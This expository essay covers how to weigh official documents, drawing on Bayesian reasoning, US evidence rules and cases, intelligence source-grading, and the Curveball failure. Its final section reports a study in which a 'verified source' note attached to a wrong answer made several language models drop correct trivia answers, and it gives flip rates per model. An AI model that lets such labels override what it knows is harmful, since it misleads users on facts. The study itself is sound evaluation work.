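Self-interest can make a finding much weaker evidence. If the port authority managed the quay and might be liable, it could blame the contractor in 90% of cases where the contractor was at fault and 75% where it was not. The ratio would be 1.2, and the authority's report would raise the belief only from 30% to 34%. If the authority admitted fault, its report would be much more persuasive, because the admission would go against its own interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Bias is one explanation, though companies may also choose to test drugs that already look promising.

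If an authority's report only repeats a rival firm's account, it is no better evidence of fault than the rival's own word, unless the authority tested the account or would not have published a false one.

Some sources have no access to the event. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to someone describe the make and colour of passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. An investigator who arrives after a collapse is in a better position than that speaker, because the broken parts are still there to examine. A press officer who has seen neither the parts nor the logs is in nearly the same position as the speaker.

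Readers have more trouble deciding how far to trust an official account when the public disputes it. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that people should defer to institutions that claim authority on a subject when the other institutions of civil society accept that claim. Hayward (2023), in *The Applied Epistemology of Official Stories*, replies that people accept most official statements without question, so the few they seriously challenge may be exceptions to the general record of accuracy. This is a fair reason not to judge a disputed accident report by the accuracy of passport instructions. But a challenge should lower a reader's trust in a report only to the extent that people challenge false reports more often than true ones.

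## How courts separate authenticity from proof

Suppose the crane collapse injured a dockworker, who sues the contractor in a US federal court and wants the jury to see the port authority's report. The dockworker's lawyer has to show that the report is genuine and, separately, that the jury may use it for the lawyer's intended purpose. The jurors decide whether to believe the report only after the lawyer has shown both. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, govern what reaches the jury.

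### Showing that the report is genuine

Under Rule 901, a party who offers a document needs evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the document is what the party claims. The evidence is sufficient if a reasonable juror could think the document is more likely genuine than not, even if the judge is not convinced.

*Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) gives the example of an invented email in which a supervisor, Bob, tells a saleswoman that women cannot do the job she wants. She offers it as proof of discrimination. It came from Bob's work account on a day when he was in the office, it bears his name, and he knew about its subject. If Bob's lawyer objects only that a colleague could have used his unlocked computer, the judge should admit the email, because if that mere possibility were enough to exclude it, no email could be admitted. If five witnesses will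 testify that Bob was in a meeting on another floor, where the company president forbade phones, the judge would still let the jury see the email, but the jurors would have to decide whether Bob wrote it before using it against him.

Under Rule 902, a document with the seal of a US public body and an official's signature is self-authenticating, meaning nobody has to testify about where it came from. The same rule covers publications that appear to come from a public authority. The drafters' notes, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), explain that seals are trusted because forgery is a crime and fairly easy to detect. The other side can still argue that a sealed document is forged. The notes also warn that authentication "by no means assures admission", because other objections, such as hearsay, may remain. The dockworker's lawyer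 could therefore authenticate the report with a signed and sealed copy without yet proving anything about the inspection.

Foreign seals are harder to use, as the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Gordian A. Ndubizu* (2026) shows. Prosecutors accused Ndubizu, a New Jersey pharmacy owner, of tax offences that included hiding his control over a Nigerian company's bank account. His lawyers offered a report from Nigeria's Corporate Affairs Commission to show that he had stopped being a director of the company in 2013. The report had the commission's seal and its registrar general's signature, but the rules also require a certificate, typically from a diplomat, that a foreign official's signature is genuine. The defence had not obtained one. It had a Nigerian lawyer who said they had collected the report from the commission, but the lawyer did not work there and had no personal knowledge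 of how the report was produced. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the report. Neither court found that it was forged or that its contents were false.

Courts disagree about how much authentication has to establish. In *What Authentication Requires*, Johnson (2025) discusses a California murder trial in which police had found photographs of guns on the phone of the defendant, Deonte Walker. His lawyer objected that nobody had shown the guns were real. An appeals court held that prosecutors had authenticated the pictures as "gun photos found on defendant's phone", and that this was enough. According to Johnson, most courts also require proof of the facts that make an exhibit relevant. For a photograph, that generally includes proof that it accurately shows what it appears to show. Johnson prefers the narrower approach, in which a party has to prove only what it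 claims about the exhibit. This approach is closer to how archivists use the word "authentic". The broader approach makes accuracy partly a matter of authentication, so a lawyer who says a court "authenticated" a photograph may mean more than that the file is genuine.

### What the lawyer wants to prove with it

Rule 801 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025) defines hearsay as a statement that its maker did not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless an exception applies. The drafters' notes in *Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) list perception, memory and narration as factors in evaluating a witness. A lawyer can question a witness about what they saw, how well they remember it and what they meant, but cannot question a document.

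Whether a statement is hearsay depends on why a party offers it, so the same statement can be hearsay in one lawsuit and not in another. The authority's statement that the contractor skipped the inspection is hearsay if the dockworker offers it to prove that the contractor did so.

Now suppose the authority sends its report to every terminal operator in the port. A month later, a second crane maintained by the same contractor falls at one of those terminals. The injured workers sue the operator and offer the same sentence to show that the operator had notice of a possible problem and did nothing. This use is not hearsay, because the operator received a warning whether or not the authority was right about the first crane. The workers still have to prove that the operator received the report, and the judge can instruct the jury to consider the sentence only as evidence of notice. To prove that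 the contractor skipped an inspection, the workers would need an exception to the hearsay rule or other evidence.

Some documents raise no hearsay problem because they do not describe anything that happened. A teaching outline from Indiana University gives the example of an employee handbook that explains how to file a grievance. The contract that requires the contractor to inspect the crane is similar, since the dockworker would offer it to show what the parties agreed to.

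A lawyer cannot avoid the rule by naming a different purpose. Ndubizu also offered accounting records on the letterhead of a Nigerian firm. He argued that the jury didn't need to believe the figures, only that he had relied on the firm's work when he wrote ledgers for his tax preparer. The Third Circuit held that the records were still hearsay, because his argument worked only if the firm had really prepared them, as the records implied. It added that authentication would not solve this problem. The ruling does not bind later courts, and this part of its reasoning is debatable, since authentication normally settles who prepared a document. But it is right to ask whether an argument depends on an unstated assumption that something in the document is true.

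The defendant's identity also matters. If the dockworker sued the port authority and offered the authority's own report against it, the report would generally not count as hearsay. The rules exempt a party's own statements, including its employees' statements about their work, when an opponent offers them, and the opponent does not have to show that they are trustworthy.

### Business records and Palmer v. Hoffman

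Some of the best evidence about the inspection may be in the contractor's log. Rule 803(6) is an exception to the hearsay rule that lets a party use such a log to prove the events in it, on five conditions:

- Somebody with knowledge made the entry, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time.
- The firm kept the log in the course of a regular activity.
- Making entries of this kind was a regular practice.
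- A custodian or other qualified witness establishes all this, in testimony or in a certificate.
- The other side does not show that the source of the information or the way the firm prepared the log makes it untrustworthy.

An archivist would recognize most of these conditions, because they concern how the record was made. Rule 803(7) treats gaps in a regularly kept log similarly, so the dockworker could offer a missing entry as evidence that no inspection took place, unless the contractor showed that the log was untrustworthy.

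The exception exists because businesses stake their own money on such records. Judge Learned Hand wrote that people accept them "upon the faith of the routine itself", and that no debtor would need to pay a large company if every clerk involved had to testify. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted Hand in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), which also set an important limit on the exception.

On the night of December 25, 1940, an accident at a railway crossing in Massachusetts killed Hoffman's wife. Hoffman sued, and the jury had to decide whether the train's crew had failed to ring a bell, blow a whistle or keep a light burning. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer had given a signed statement to a railroad manager and a representative of the state utilities commission. The engineer died before the trial. The railroad offered the statement under a 1936 law on business records, and argued that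 taking such statements was part of its regular business.

The Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts that the statement should be excluded. Payrolls and bills of lading help a railroad to run, but an accident statement is useful "in litigating, not in railroading". If making a record regularly were enough to admit it, any company could routinely record its own version of its accidents and use those records in its defence. By the same reasoning, the crane contractor could not easily use a report that its managers wrote after the collapse to prove that they had inspected the crane, even if they always wrote such reports.

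*Palmer* does not exclude every accident report. A law review note, *Evidence-Hearsay-Admissbility of Accident Reports Under the Federal Business Records Act*, describes a seaman who slipped on a walkway that the defendant was contracted to maintain. His superior wrote a report, which had to accompany the seaman's claim for government compensation. The trial judge excluded the report, but an appeals court reversed and ordered a new trial. A reader should therefore consider who wrote an accident report and why, as well as when.

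### Official findings and Beech Aircraft v. Rainey

The port authority's report would be admitted, if at all, under Rule 803(8), the exception for public records. A public office's record can prove the office's activities and things its staff observed while under a legal duty to report them. In a civil case, it can also prove "factual findings" from a legally authorised investigation. As with business records, the other side can have the record excluded by showing that it is untrustworthy.

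Courts disagreed for years about whether "factual findings" included an investigator's conclusions about cause. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). On July 13, 1982, a Navy training aircraft crashed at an airfield in Alabama, killing the instructor, Barbara Ann Rainey, and her student, Donald Bruce Knowlton. They had apparently turned too early, then banked sharply to avoid another aircraft and lost height. Their spouses sued the manufacturer and the company that serviced the aircraft, arguing that a fuel-control defect had caused the engine to lose power. The companies blamed pilot error.

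The companies relied partly on a report that a Navy officer, William Morgan, had completed within six weeks. Morgan wrote that it was "almost impossible to determine exactly what happened" because both pilots were dead and fire had destroyed most of the aircraft. He then described what he considered the most likely sequence of events, but added that a loss of engine power remained possible. He concluded that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep a proper distance from the other aircraft. The trial judge let the jury see Morgan's statement that the events were almost impossible to determine and his conclusion about the probable cause, but removed the sentence about engine power. The jury found for the companies.

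The Supreme Court held that a judge may admit an investigator's conclusions if they come from a factual investigation and are trustworthy. It found no workable way to separate fact from opinion. For example, Morgan had listed as a fact that the engine was running at reduced power on impact, but he had presumably inferred this from the wreckage. To guard against bad reports, the Court relied instead on the trustworthiness test and the other side's right to present evidence against the conclusions.

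The Court repeated four factors that the rule's drafters had suggested for judging trustworthiness: how promptly the investigation took place, the investigator's skill or experience, whether there was a hearing, and possible bias if the investigator wrote with a lawsuit in mind. An Ohio court, for example, had excluded a similar Navy report on another crash because an inexperienced investigator had prepared it in a highly complex field. In the crane case, the contractor could point out that the port authority might itself be liable and had held no hearing. The dockworker could reply that experienced engineers had examined the wreckage within days.

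*Beech* would probably help the dockworker get the authority's finding that a missed inspection caused the collapse admitted as evidence. It helps less with a finding that the contractor was legally at fault, because the Court expressly left open whether legal conclusions in an official report count as factual findings.

The Court also ruled on selective quotation in this case. Rainey's husband, also a Navy flight instructor, had sent Morgan a long letter arguing that engine failure had caused the crash. At trial, the companies' lawyer asked him to confirm two passages that seemed to support pilot error, and the judge stopped his own lawyer from asking about the rest. Nobody doubted that the letter was genuine or that it contained those passages, but the Court held that the jury had been given a distorted picture of it. When one side uses part of a document in a misleading way, the other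 side may introduce the part that corrects it.

Rule 803(8) is narrower in criminal cases. If prosecutors charged the contractor with manslaughter, they could not use the exception to introduce the authority's findings against it, even though the report would be just as reliable as in the civil trial. The contractor could still use the exception to introduce findings in its favour against the government.

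### Other people's statements inside the report

Most investigators learn part of what they know from other people. Rule 805 deals with this by requiring a separate exception for each layer of hearsay. If an engineer at the port authority writes that a rival firm's manager said the contractor never inspected anything, Rule 803(8) may cover the engineer's report, but it does not cover the manager's statement. In this case, the following statements might appear in the report:

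| Statement in the authority's report | Can the dockworker use it against the contractor as proof? |
|---|---|
| The contractor's foreman, while still employed there: "We never got round to the inspection" | Yes, because it is a statement by the contractor's own employee about the job |
| The crane driver, over the radio during the collapse: "The mast is leaning" | Yes, because the driver described the event while it was happening |
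| An entry copied from the contractor's inspection log | Yes, if the log meets the conditions for business records |
| The rival's manager, a week later: "They never inspect anything" | Probably not, unless the manager testifies or some other exception applies |

An investigator can still use other people's statements to reach a conclusion. In *Beech*, the Supreme Court quoted the evidence scholar Charles McCormick, who thought official reports should be admissible even when they rest partly on what others told the investigator. It also cited a case in which a court admitted a police officer's conclusion that a vehicle had apparently run a red light. The officer had examined the accident scene and interviewed one of the drivers. If the port authority had checked the rival's story against gate records and then made its own finding, that finding would have a good chance of being admitted.

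### What judges accept without proof

A judge can accept a fact without hearing evidence, by taking "judicial notice" of it, if the fact is beyond reasonable dispute. This often comes up early in a case, when a defendant attaches official documents to a request for dismissal.

*Lee v. City of Los Angeles* (2001) concerned Kerry Sanders, a mentally disabled man whom Los Angeles police arrested and officials sent to prison in New York in place of a fugitive named Robert Sanders. Before leaving California, Kerry Sanders had signed a form waiving his right to contest the transfer. When his mother sued, the trial judge relied on the court records of this waiver. The Ninth Circuit held that the judge could accept that a hearing had taken place and that Sanders had signed the form, but not that the waiver was valid. The same rule applies to judicial opinions. Alexi's *Can a court take judicial notice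 of another court's opinion?* quotes the Ninth Circuit as allowing judicial notice of an opinion's existence, but "not for the truth of the facts recited therein".

In *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics, Inc.* (2018), the Ninth Circuit applied the distinction to company documents. Investors accused Orexigen, a biotechnology firm, of misleading them about a trial of its obesity drug. The company wanted the judge to consider the transcript of a conference call with investors. Nobody disputed that the transcript existed, but according to Kessler Topaz's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Contours of Judicial Notice and Incorporation by Reference*, the appeals court thought reasonable people could disagree about what the call had disclosed, so the trial judge should not have decided this by judicial notice. Alston & Bird (2018) report that the court treated a European regulator's report the same way. The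 trial judge had been right, however, to take judicial notice of the date of the firm's international patent application.

In Orexigen, the Ninth Circuit also applied a related doctrine, under which a judge treats a document as part of the complaint if the complaint relies on it heavily. This prevents plaintiffs from quoting only the helpful parts of a document. The court warned that a judge should not then assume the document is true just to contradict facts the plaintiffs have properly alleged. In the crane example, a judge could take judicial notice that the port authority published a report on a certain date, but if the contractor disputed that the inspection was skipped, the dockworker would still have to prove it.

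### Accident reports that Congress keeps out

Courts must exclude some official findings even when they are genuine and careful. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and other major transport accidents in the United States. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), bars any part of a board report on an accident from being admitted as evidence or used in a civil lawsuit for damages arising from a matter in the report. An injured passenger suing for damages therefore cannot show the jury the board's conclusion about the probable cause of a crash.

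The board's regulations limit this rule to reports that contain the board's own determinations, such as probable cause. Its investigators also write factual reports on subjects such as wreckage, weather and recordings. The statute does not bar these, though a party may still object to parts of them as hearsay. The jury can therefore learn much of what the investigators found and draw its own conclusion about the cause.

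The policy is much older than the board. In *Palmer*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1910 law that required railroads to report accidents to a federal commission and barred the use of these reports and the commission's own investigations in damages suits. The Court thought such reports had at least as good a claim to objectivity as the engineer's statement, but Congress had still excluded them. The usual explanation is that Congress wanted to keep safety investigators out of liability disputes and leave the question of cause to the jury.

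The effect can look arbitrary. Morgan's conclusion about the Navy crash was admissible because a Navy officer wrote it, but if the board had reached the same conclusion in a report on a civilian crash, the statute would have kept it out. Like Morgan's report, the crane report would normally fall outside the statute, because it came from a port authority and not the board.

### Old documents

Under one exception, authenticating a document is enough to make its contents admissible. Rule 803(16) lets a party use a statement in a document to prove that the statement is true if the document was prepared before January 1, 1998 and its authenticity is established. One way to authenticate such a document is to show that it is at least 20 years old, has nothing suspicious about its appearance, and was in a place where a genuine one would probably be.

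The drafters adopted the rule partly because witnesses to old events may be dead or impossible to find. They also reasoned that a fraud is unlikely to remain useful after decades, and that an old document probably predates the present dispute, so its author had less reason to shape it for a lawsuit. These are good reasons to worry less about forgery and bias, but much weaker reasons to think that the author knew the facts. For example, the rule could let a party offer the 1962 Northwoods memorandum as evidence that Fidel Castro was backing subversion in four countries, as the memorandum claims.

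The ancient documents exception originally covered any document at least 20 years old, so each year it would have admitted another year's worth of emails and web pages. According to *§ 33.14 Ancient Documents*, the rule's drafters feared that it would let in large amounts of unreliable electronic material, because nobody has to show that an old document is reliable. In 2017 they kept the exception but fixed the cut-off at 1998. A crane report from 1988 could therefore be admissible as proof of what it says once somebody authenticated it, while a report from 2008 would have to satisfy another exception.

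### How much weight the evidence gets

Once a judge admits the crane report, the jurors can believe all, part or none of it. The contractor can call its own engineers, point out gaps in the authority's investigation, and argue that the authority was protecting itself. In a civil case, the dockworker has to persuade the jury that the claim is more likely true than not. With the invented error rates used earlier, the report raised the probability that the contractor was at fault from 30% to 46%. If those figures were right and there was no other evidence, the dockworker should lose, even though the report was genuine, admissible and in the dockworker's favour.

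Weight matters even more at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states and has very few rules for excluding documents. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of an unlawful invasion and of looting its natural resources. The evidence included reports from the United Nations, governments and campaign groups. The judges were cautious about material prepared specially for the case and material from a single source. They preferred evidence given at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge, and paid particular attention to states' statements against their own interests.

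This approach favoured the report of the Porter Commission, a judicial inquiry that Uganda itself had set up and that had questioned witnesses directly. The judges set aside other material because it was second-hand or uncorroborated, or did not support the claim that Congo had cited it for. They concluded from the Porter report and a UN panel's reports that Ugandan soldiers, including very senior officers, had taken part in looting. They did not find enough evidence that the looting was government policy, but Uganda was still legally responsible for what its soldiers had done.

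### Where the courtroom is a poor guide

A private reader can ask the same questions as a court, in the same order: who made the document, what somebody is using it to prove, how its author knew, and whether each person quoted in it was in a position to know. The reader does not have to follow the court's rules for excluding evidence. Courts keep out some good evidence for reasons of fairness and policy that have little to do with whether a statement is true. For example, a defendant should be able to question an accuser, one side may have missed a deadline or failed to provide a certificate, or Congress may want to protect safety investigations.

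Someone who wants to know why an aircraft crashed should usually start with the National Transportation Safety Board's report, even though a jury in a damages case could not see it. Hearsay is also often excellent evidence outside court, and a reader who ignored all of it would have to give up most history and nearly all news. The drafters of the rules quoted a complaint that the old insistence on proving documents genuine "departs sharply from men's customs in ordinary affairs".

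Courts also have to reach a decision. If the evidence about the crane is evenly balanced, the dockworker loses, because the dockworker has the burden of proof. A private reader with the same evidence can leave the question open and look for the gate records.

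## How intelligence analysts grade the source and the report

An informant's claim may pass through a case officer and a foreign spy service before it reaches an intelligence analyst as a few lines of text. The analyst usually cannot question the informant, so an officer who handles the report gives it a grade such as B2, in which the letter rates the source and the number rates the report. British naval intelligence developed this system, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, 2025).

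The labels below come from a 1971 US Army manual, which Samet (1975) reproduces in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. The manual calls the second scale "accuracy".

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
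| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter grade reflects the source's past performance, and the number grade reflects how the new report compares with other information. Under a 2003 NATO standard, a 1 requires a separate source for the same information, and a 5 means that the report contradicts earlier information or departs sharply from the target's known behaviour. Officers are supposed to judge the two grades independently, so a good source should not improve the number and an odd report should not lower the letter.

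F and 6 mean that the source or the report can't be judged, so the worst grades are E and 5. An F source has no record yet and may turn out to be excellent, while an E source has a bad record. A program that converts the letters A to F into scores from six down to one would rank a new source below one with a bad record, and a language model that receives these grades from another model might make the same mistake.

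### Grading the crane report

Suppose the port authority has investigated dozens of accidents, and later laboratory tests and court rulings have nearly always supported its findings. An analyst might give it an A. The number for its statement that the contractor skipped the inspection would depend on what else the analyst finds:

| Other evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Nothing that bears on the inspection | A6 |
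| A crew member whom the authority never interviewed says nobody inspected the crane, and gate records show no inspector entering | A1 |
| Gate records and dated photographs show an inspector on the mast that week | A5 |

A5 is a coherent grade because a source that is right 19 times out of 20 is still wrong once, and its record doesn't show which report is the wrong one. The opposite grade, E1, is coherent too. A rival firm that has often lied about the contractor might report the skipped inspection, and the gate records might confirm the report.

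Each statement in the report needs its own grade. The finding about the inspection could be A1 while the finding about the cause is only A3. If the authority is repeating what the rival's manager told it, the analyst has to grade the manager as well. A grade of 1 also requires a second, independent source, and a copy of the authority's report doesn't count.

The code has no grade for whether a document is genuine. An analyst authenticates a document to learn whose track record to look up. If the port authority wrote the report, the authority's A applies, and if an unknown forger wrote it, the source is probably an F. Authentication alone does not determine the number, so treating the authority's A as a 1 would mistake authenticity for proof.

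### How officers use the grades

The first field evidence came from a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace. *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969) says the researchers examined all the messages that two US Army divisions filed during seven days of an exercise. Fewer than half of the reports from the field had grades. When officers had no standard form and wrote on plain paper, they left the grades out.

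According to Samet, 74% of the graded reports were B2. In 87%, the letter and number came from the same row of the table. Reliable sources do send mostly true reports, so this doesn't prove that officers copied one grade from the other. Exercises also rarely included deceptive messages, as Ringel and colleagues note, so officers may have had few reports that deserved an A5. But a grade given to three-quarters of reports is little help in choosing between them.

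Baker and Mace then asked officers on an intelligence course to grade reports, and compared their grades with the school's answers. The officers differed from the school on about 15% of the letters and 49% of the numbers. A flow chart of yes-or-no questions did not make them faster or more accurate.

Samet studied how 37 Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course interpreted the grades. They did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps, and they had two reports, each naming a different camp. One report might be graded A3 and the other C1. The captains believed the report with the better number in 72% of choices in the first session and 78% in the second.

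In another task, a computer fault had supposedly deleted one of the two grades, and the captains estimated what it had been. Ten of them treated the surviving grade as no guide, which Samet took to be the manual's position. The other 27 expected an A to go with a 1, a B with a 2, and so on. That does not show that they would have graded reports wrongly, because two officers who judged source and report separately could still produce matching grades if good sources usually tell the truth. The captains' questionnaire answers are more direct evidence of a problem, because 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

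Samet also asked how likely an attack was if a report with a given grade predicted it. These were the average answers, in per cent:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| **2** | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
| **3** | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| **4** | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| **5** | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

The captains gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source a 75% chance of being true, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source only 38%. So on average, they did not treat an A for reliability as proof that a report was true. A one-step drop in credibility lowered their estimates about as much as a two-step drop in reliability.

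### What the grades mean to readers today

Kelly and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and one with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six grades without any accompanying report: A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They gave every rating except trustworthiness twice, so the researchers could measure consistency.

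Better letters and better numbers raised the ratings by similar amounts, and a better number raised them more when the source was reliable. The analysts thought E1 information slightly more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but neither group showed a significant difference in the other comparisons of accuracy. Samet's captains had relied much more on the number, perhaps because they were judging a specific event such as an attack on a camp.

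The result changed when the question used the word "trustworthy". The analysts rated A5 information as more trustworthy than E1 information, and they also favoured the better source in the other two pairs. The public favoured the better source in two of the three pairs. Although the question was about the information, people partly judged the source. An organization that asks its staff whether a document is "trustworthy" may therefore learn more about the office that issued it than about whether its contents are true.

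An earlier study found that analysts were more consistent when the two grades agreed, as in A1, than when they conflicted, as in A5. Kelly and colleagues did not confirm this in either of their experiments. In both, people were most consistent with moderately mismatched grades such as A3, and the analysts were least consistent with matched ones. The earlier study's measure of error made ratings near the ends of the scale, where matched grades tend to fall, look more consistent, while the new measure made them look slightly less consistent. When Kelly and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and compared grades with similarly moderate ratings, one of two tests supported the original finding. It is still unclear whether conflicting grades make people less consistent.

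The analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers. This suggests that professional experience makes little difference to how people read the grades, though only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales. Neither experiment tested whether people can assign grades to real reports independently.

### Criticisms and proposed repairs

The labels are vague. Samet's captains took "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" to mean anything from a 40% to an 80% chance of being true. So one officer could write "possibly true" about a claim he thought more likely false than true, and a colleague could read it as a strong endorsement. The captains largely agreed on the order of the combined grades, so the code works better for ranking reports than for stating how likely each one is to be true.

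The top credibility grade also mixes how somebody checked a report ("confirmed by other sources") with the result of the check ("probably true"). Samet asks what an officer should do when a few sources agree on something highly improbable. The 2003 definition of a 5 has a related weakness, because a true report that an enemy has changed its habits will conflict with the established pattern.

A deeper problem is that the instruction to judge the source and the report independently is ambiguous. The Army manual defined accuracy as the probability that a report is true given all other available information. If that information includes the source's record, the number already reflects the letter, and a reader who combines the two will count that record twice. If it excludes the record, the number is not the probability that the report is true, and the reader needs a rule for combining it with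 the letter, which the code does not provide.

Samet therefore proposed replacing the pair with a single probability based on everything known, including the source. With no other evidence, the source's record would be the best estimate. Agencies would still keep that record separately to help them decide which sources to use. A number such as 70% is clear, but officers would have to learn to grade accurately, so that about 70% of the reports they graded at 70% turned out to be true. A single number also doesn't show why it is low. A report at 40% may come from an excellent source whom other evidence contradicts, or from a poor source whom nobody has checked, and the two cases need different follow-up.

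Kelly and colleagues mention another proposal, by Icard, with nine categories. It describes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content as true, indeterminate or false. This separates a liar from an honest witness who had a poor view. Kelly and colleagues also suggest giving analysts a standard list of questions, or combining the judgments of several people.

None of these schemes grades the analyst's own reasoning. An analyst might read an A1 report that an inspection was skipped and conclude that this caused the collapse. The A1 applies only to the report, while the conclusion also depends on the analyst's assumption that an inspector would have found the fault. If "A1" appears beside the conclusion, the grade will seem to cover the conclusion too.

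### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. They relied almost entirely on one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. A presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction concluded in 2005 that he had made the story up.

German intelligence interviewed Curveball and passed his statements to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. The reports were genuine, but they all relied on Curveball's word alone.

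The commission found that the Pentagon service had not tried to establish whether he was telling the truth. The Germans would not let American officers question him. CIA analysts believed him largely because his account was detailed, technically plausible and in line with what they already thought about Iraq. These were reasons to investigate the account further, but they did not show that it was true, because a chemical engineer could have invented a plausible plant.

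Other evidence should have lowered the credibility rating of Curveball's story. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that the trailers supposedly used at one site, but analysts suggested that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. Another source on mobile plants appeared to confirm the story, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. The agency had not withdrawn his report, and analysts kept using it. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's story to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness account.

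The agencies had skipped source validation, which means checking who an informant is, whether he was in a position to know, and whether he has a motive to lie. Without it, Curveball was an F source, no matter how reliably the German and American services passed on his words. After the invasion, investigators in Iraq learned that he had lost his job in 1995, at about the time he said his work on the mobile plants began. American officers could not easily have checked this before the war, but they could have told their readers that nobody had checked it.

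Ignoring him would also have been a mistake, because Iraq had admitted in 1995 to an earlier biological weapons programme. An F3 would have been a reasonable starting grade, and the next step would have been to examine the site images and any independent witnesses.

### What Directive 203 asks of analysts

Intelligence failures over Iraq and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring common standards for analysis. The Director of National Intelligence responded with Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, lists its five main standards: analysis should be objective, be politically independent, be timely, draw on the available intelligence, and follow a set of rules for good analytic practice.

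Two of those nine rules deal directly with the weaknesses in the Curveball reporting. Analysts have to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, and they have to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. In the crane case, an analyst could write:

- **Information:** The port authority's engineers examined the contractor's log and found no entry for the inspection.
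- **Assumption:** The contractor recorded every inspection it carried out.
- **Judgment:** The contractor probably skipped the inspection.

A reader who knows that the crew often forgot to fill in the log can now reject the assumption and have less confidence in the judgment, without doubting the engineers. To describe the source properly in the Curveball case, analysts would have had to state that the account came from one man, through a foreign service, and that American officers had been unable to question him.

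Under other rules, analysts should explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. Officials use a detailed scoring guide to check whether reports comply. In one test of the guide, 15 people who had marked university essays each scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The test did not cover the rule about changes from earlier analysis, because the problems had no earlier analysis to compare with.

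Individual scorers agreed poorly even after training together. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 counts as poor, the reliability of a single scorer was 0.37. It was 0.61 for the average of three scorers and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Dropping the rule about charts and other visual material raised the figure for three scorers to 0.76. One person's judgment that a report meets the directive is therefore weak evidence, but a small panel's average is much stronger evidence.

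The scorers also complained that an analyst could gain marks for putting information and assumptions under separate headings even if the separation was poor, and that a clear report could score well without answering the question. The test used simple, self-contained problems and no professional assessors, so scores on real intelligence reports might be either more or less consistent. It measured only whether people agreed on the scores, not whether high-scoring reports were more often right.

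In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) considers three tests of an assessment: whether it complied with such standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He finds all three imperfect. An analyst can describe the sources honestly and reason well but still be wrong, and a careless one can be right by luck. The source description is still useful to a reader who has to act before the truth is known, because it shows what remains to be checked.

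## What official labels do to a model's answers

Intelligence officers grade a report with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the claim's credibility, and a good letter is not supposed to improve the number. Researchers can test whether language models keep these judgments separate by holding a claim fixed and changing only the source named for it, so that any change in the answers is due to the label. Some change can be reasonable, because a good source's word is evidence, but it is a mistake when the label shifts the model's answers further than the source's accuracy justifies.

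### Wrong answers from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers and asked for a one-sentence reply. They asked each question without a note, with an opening note attributing the correct answer to "the verified source", and with the same note attached to the wrong answer. They counted a "matched flip" when a model answered correctly without a note but followed the wrong note. Qwen3.5, for example, answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, then switched to Saturn after the wrong note. Counting only questions that a model answered correctly without a note keeps its ordinary mistakes out of the flip rate.

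| Model | Wrong without a note | Matched flips |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9% | 88% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 53% | 83% |
| OLMo-2 | 18% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS | 23% | 65% |
| Gemma-4 | 10% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 45% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3% | 0.6% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro almost never flipped its answers. Its flip rate is less certain than the other models' because the scoring program could parse only 77% of its replies. But the same prompts changed answers from every other model, and Kumar and Chopra treat the exception as real.

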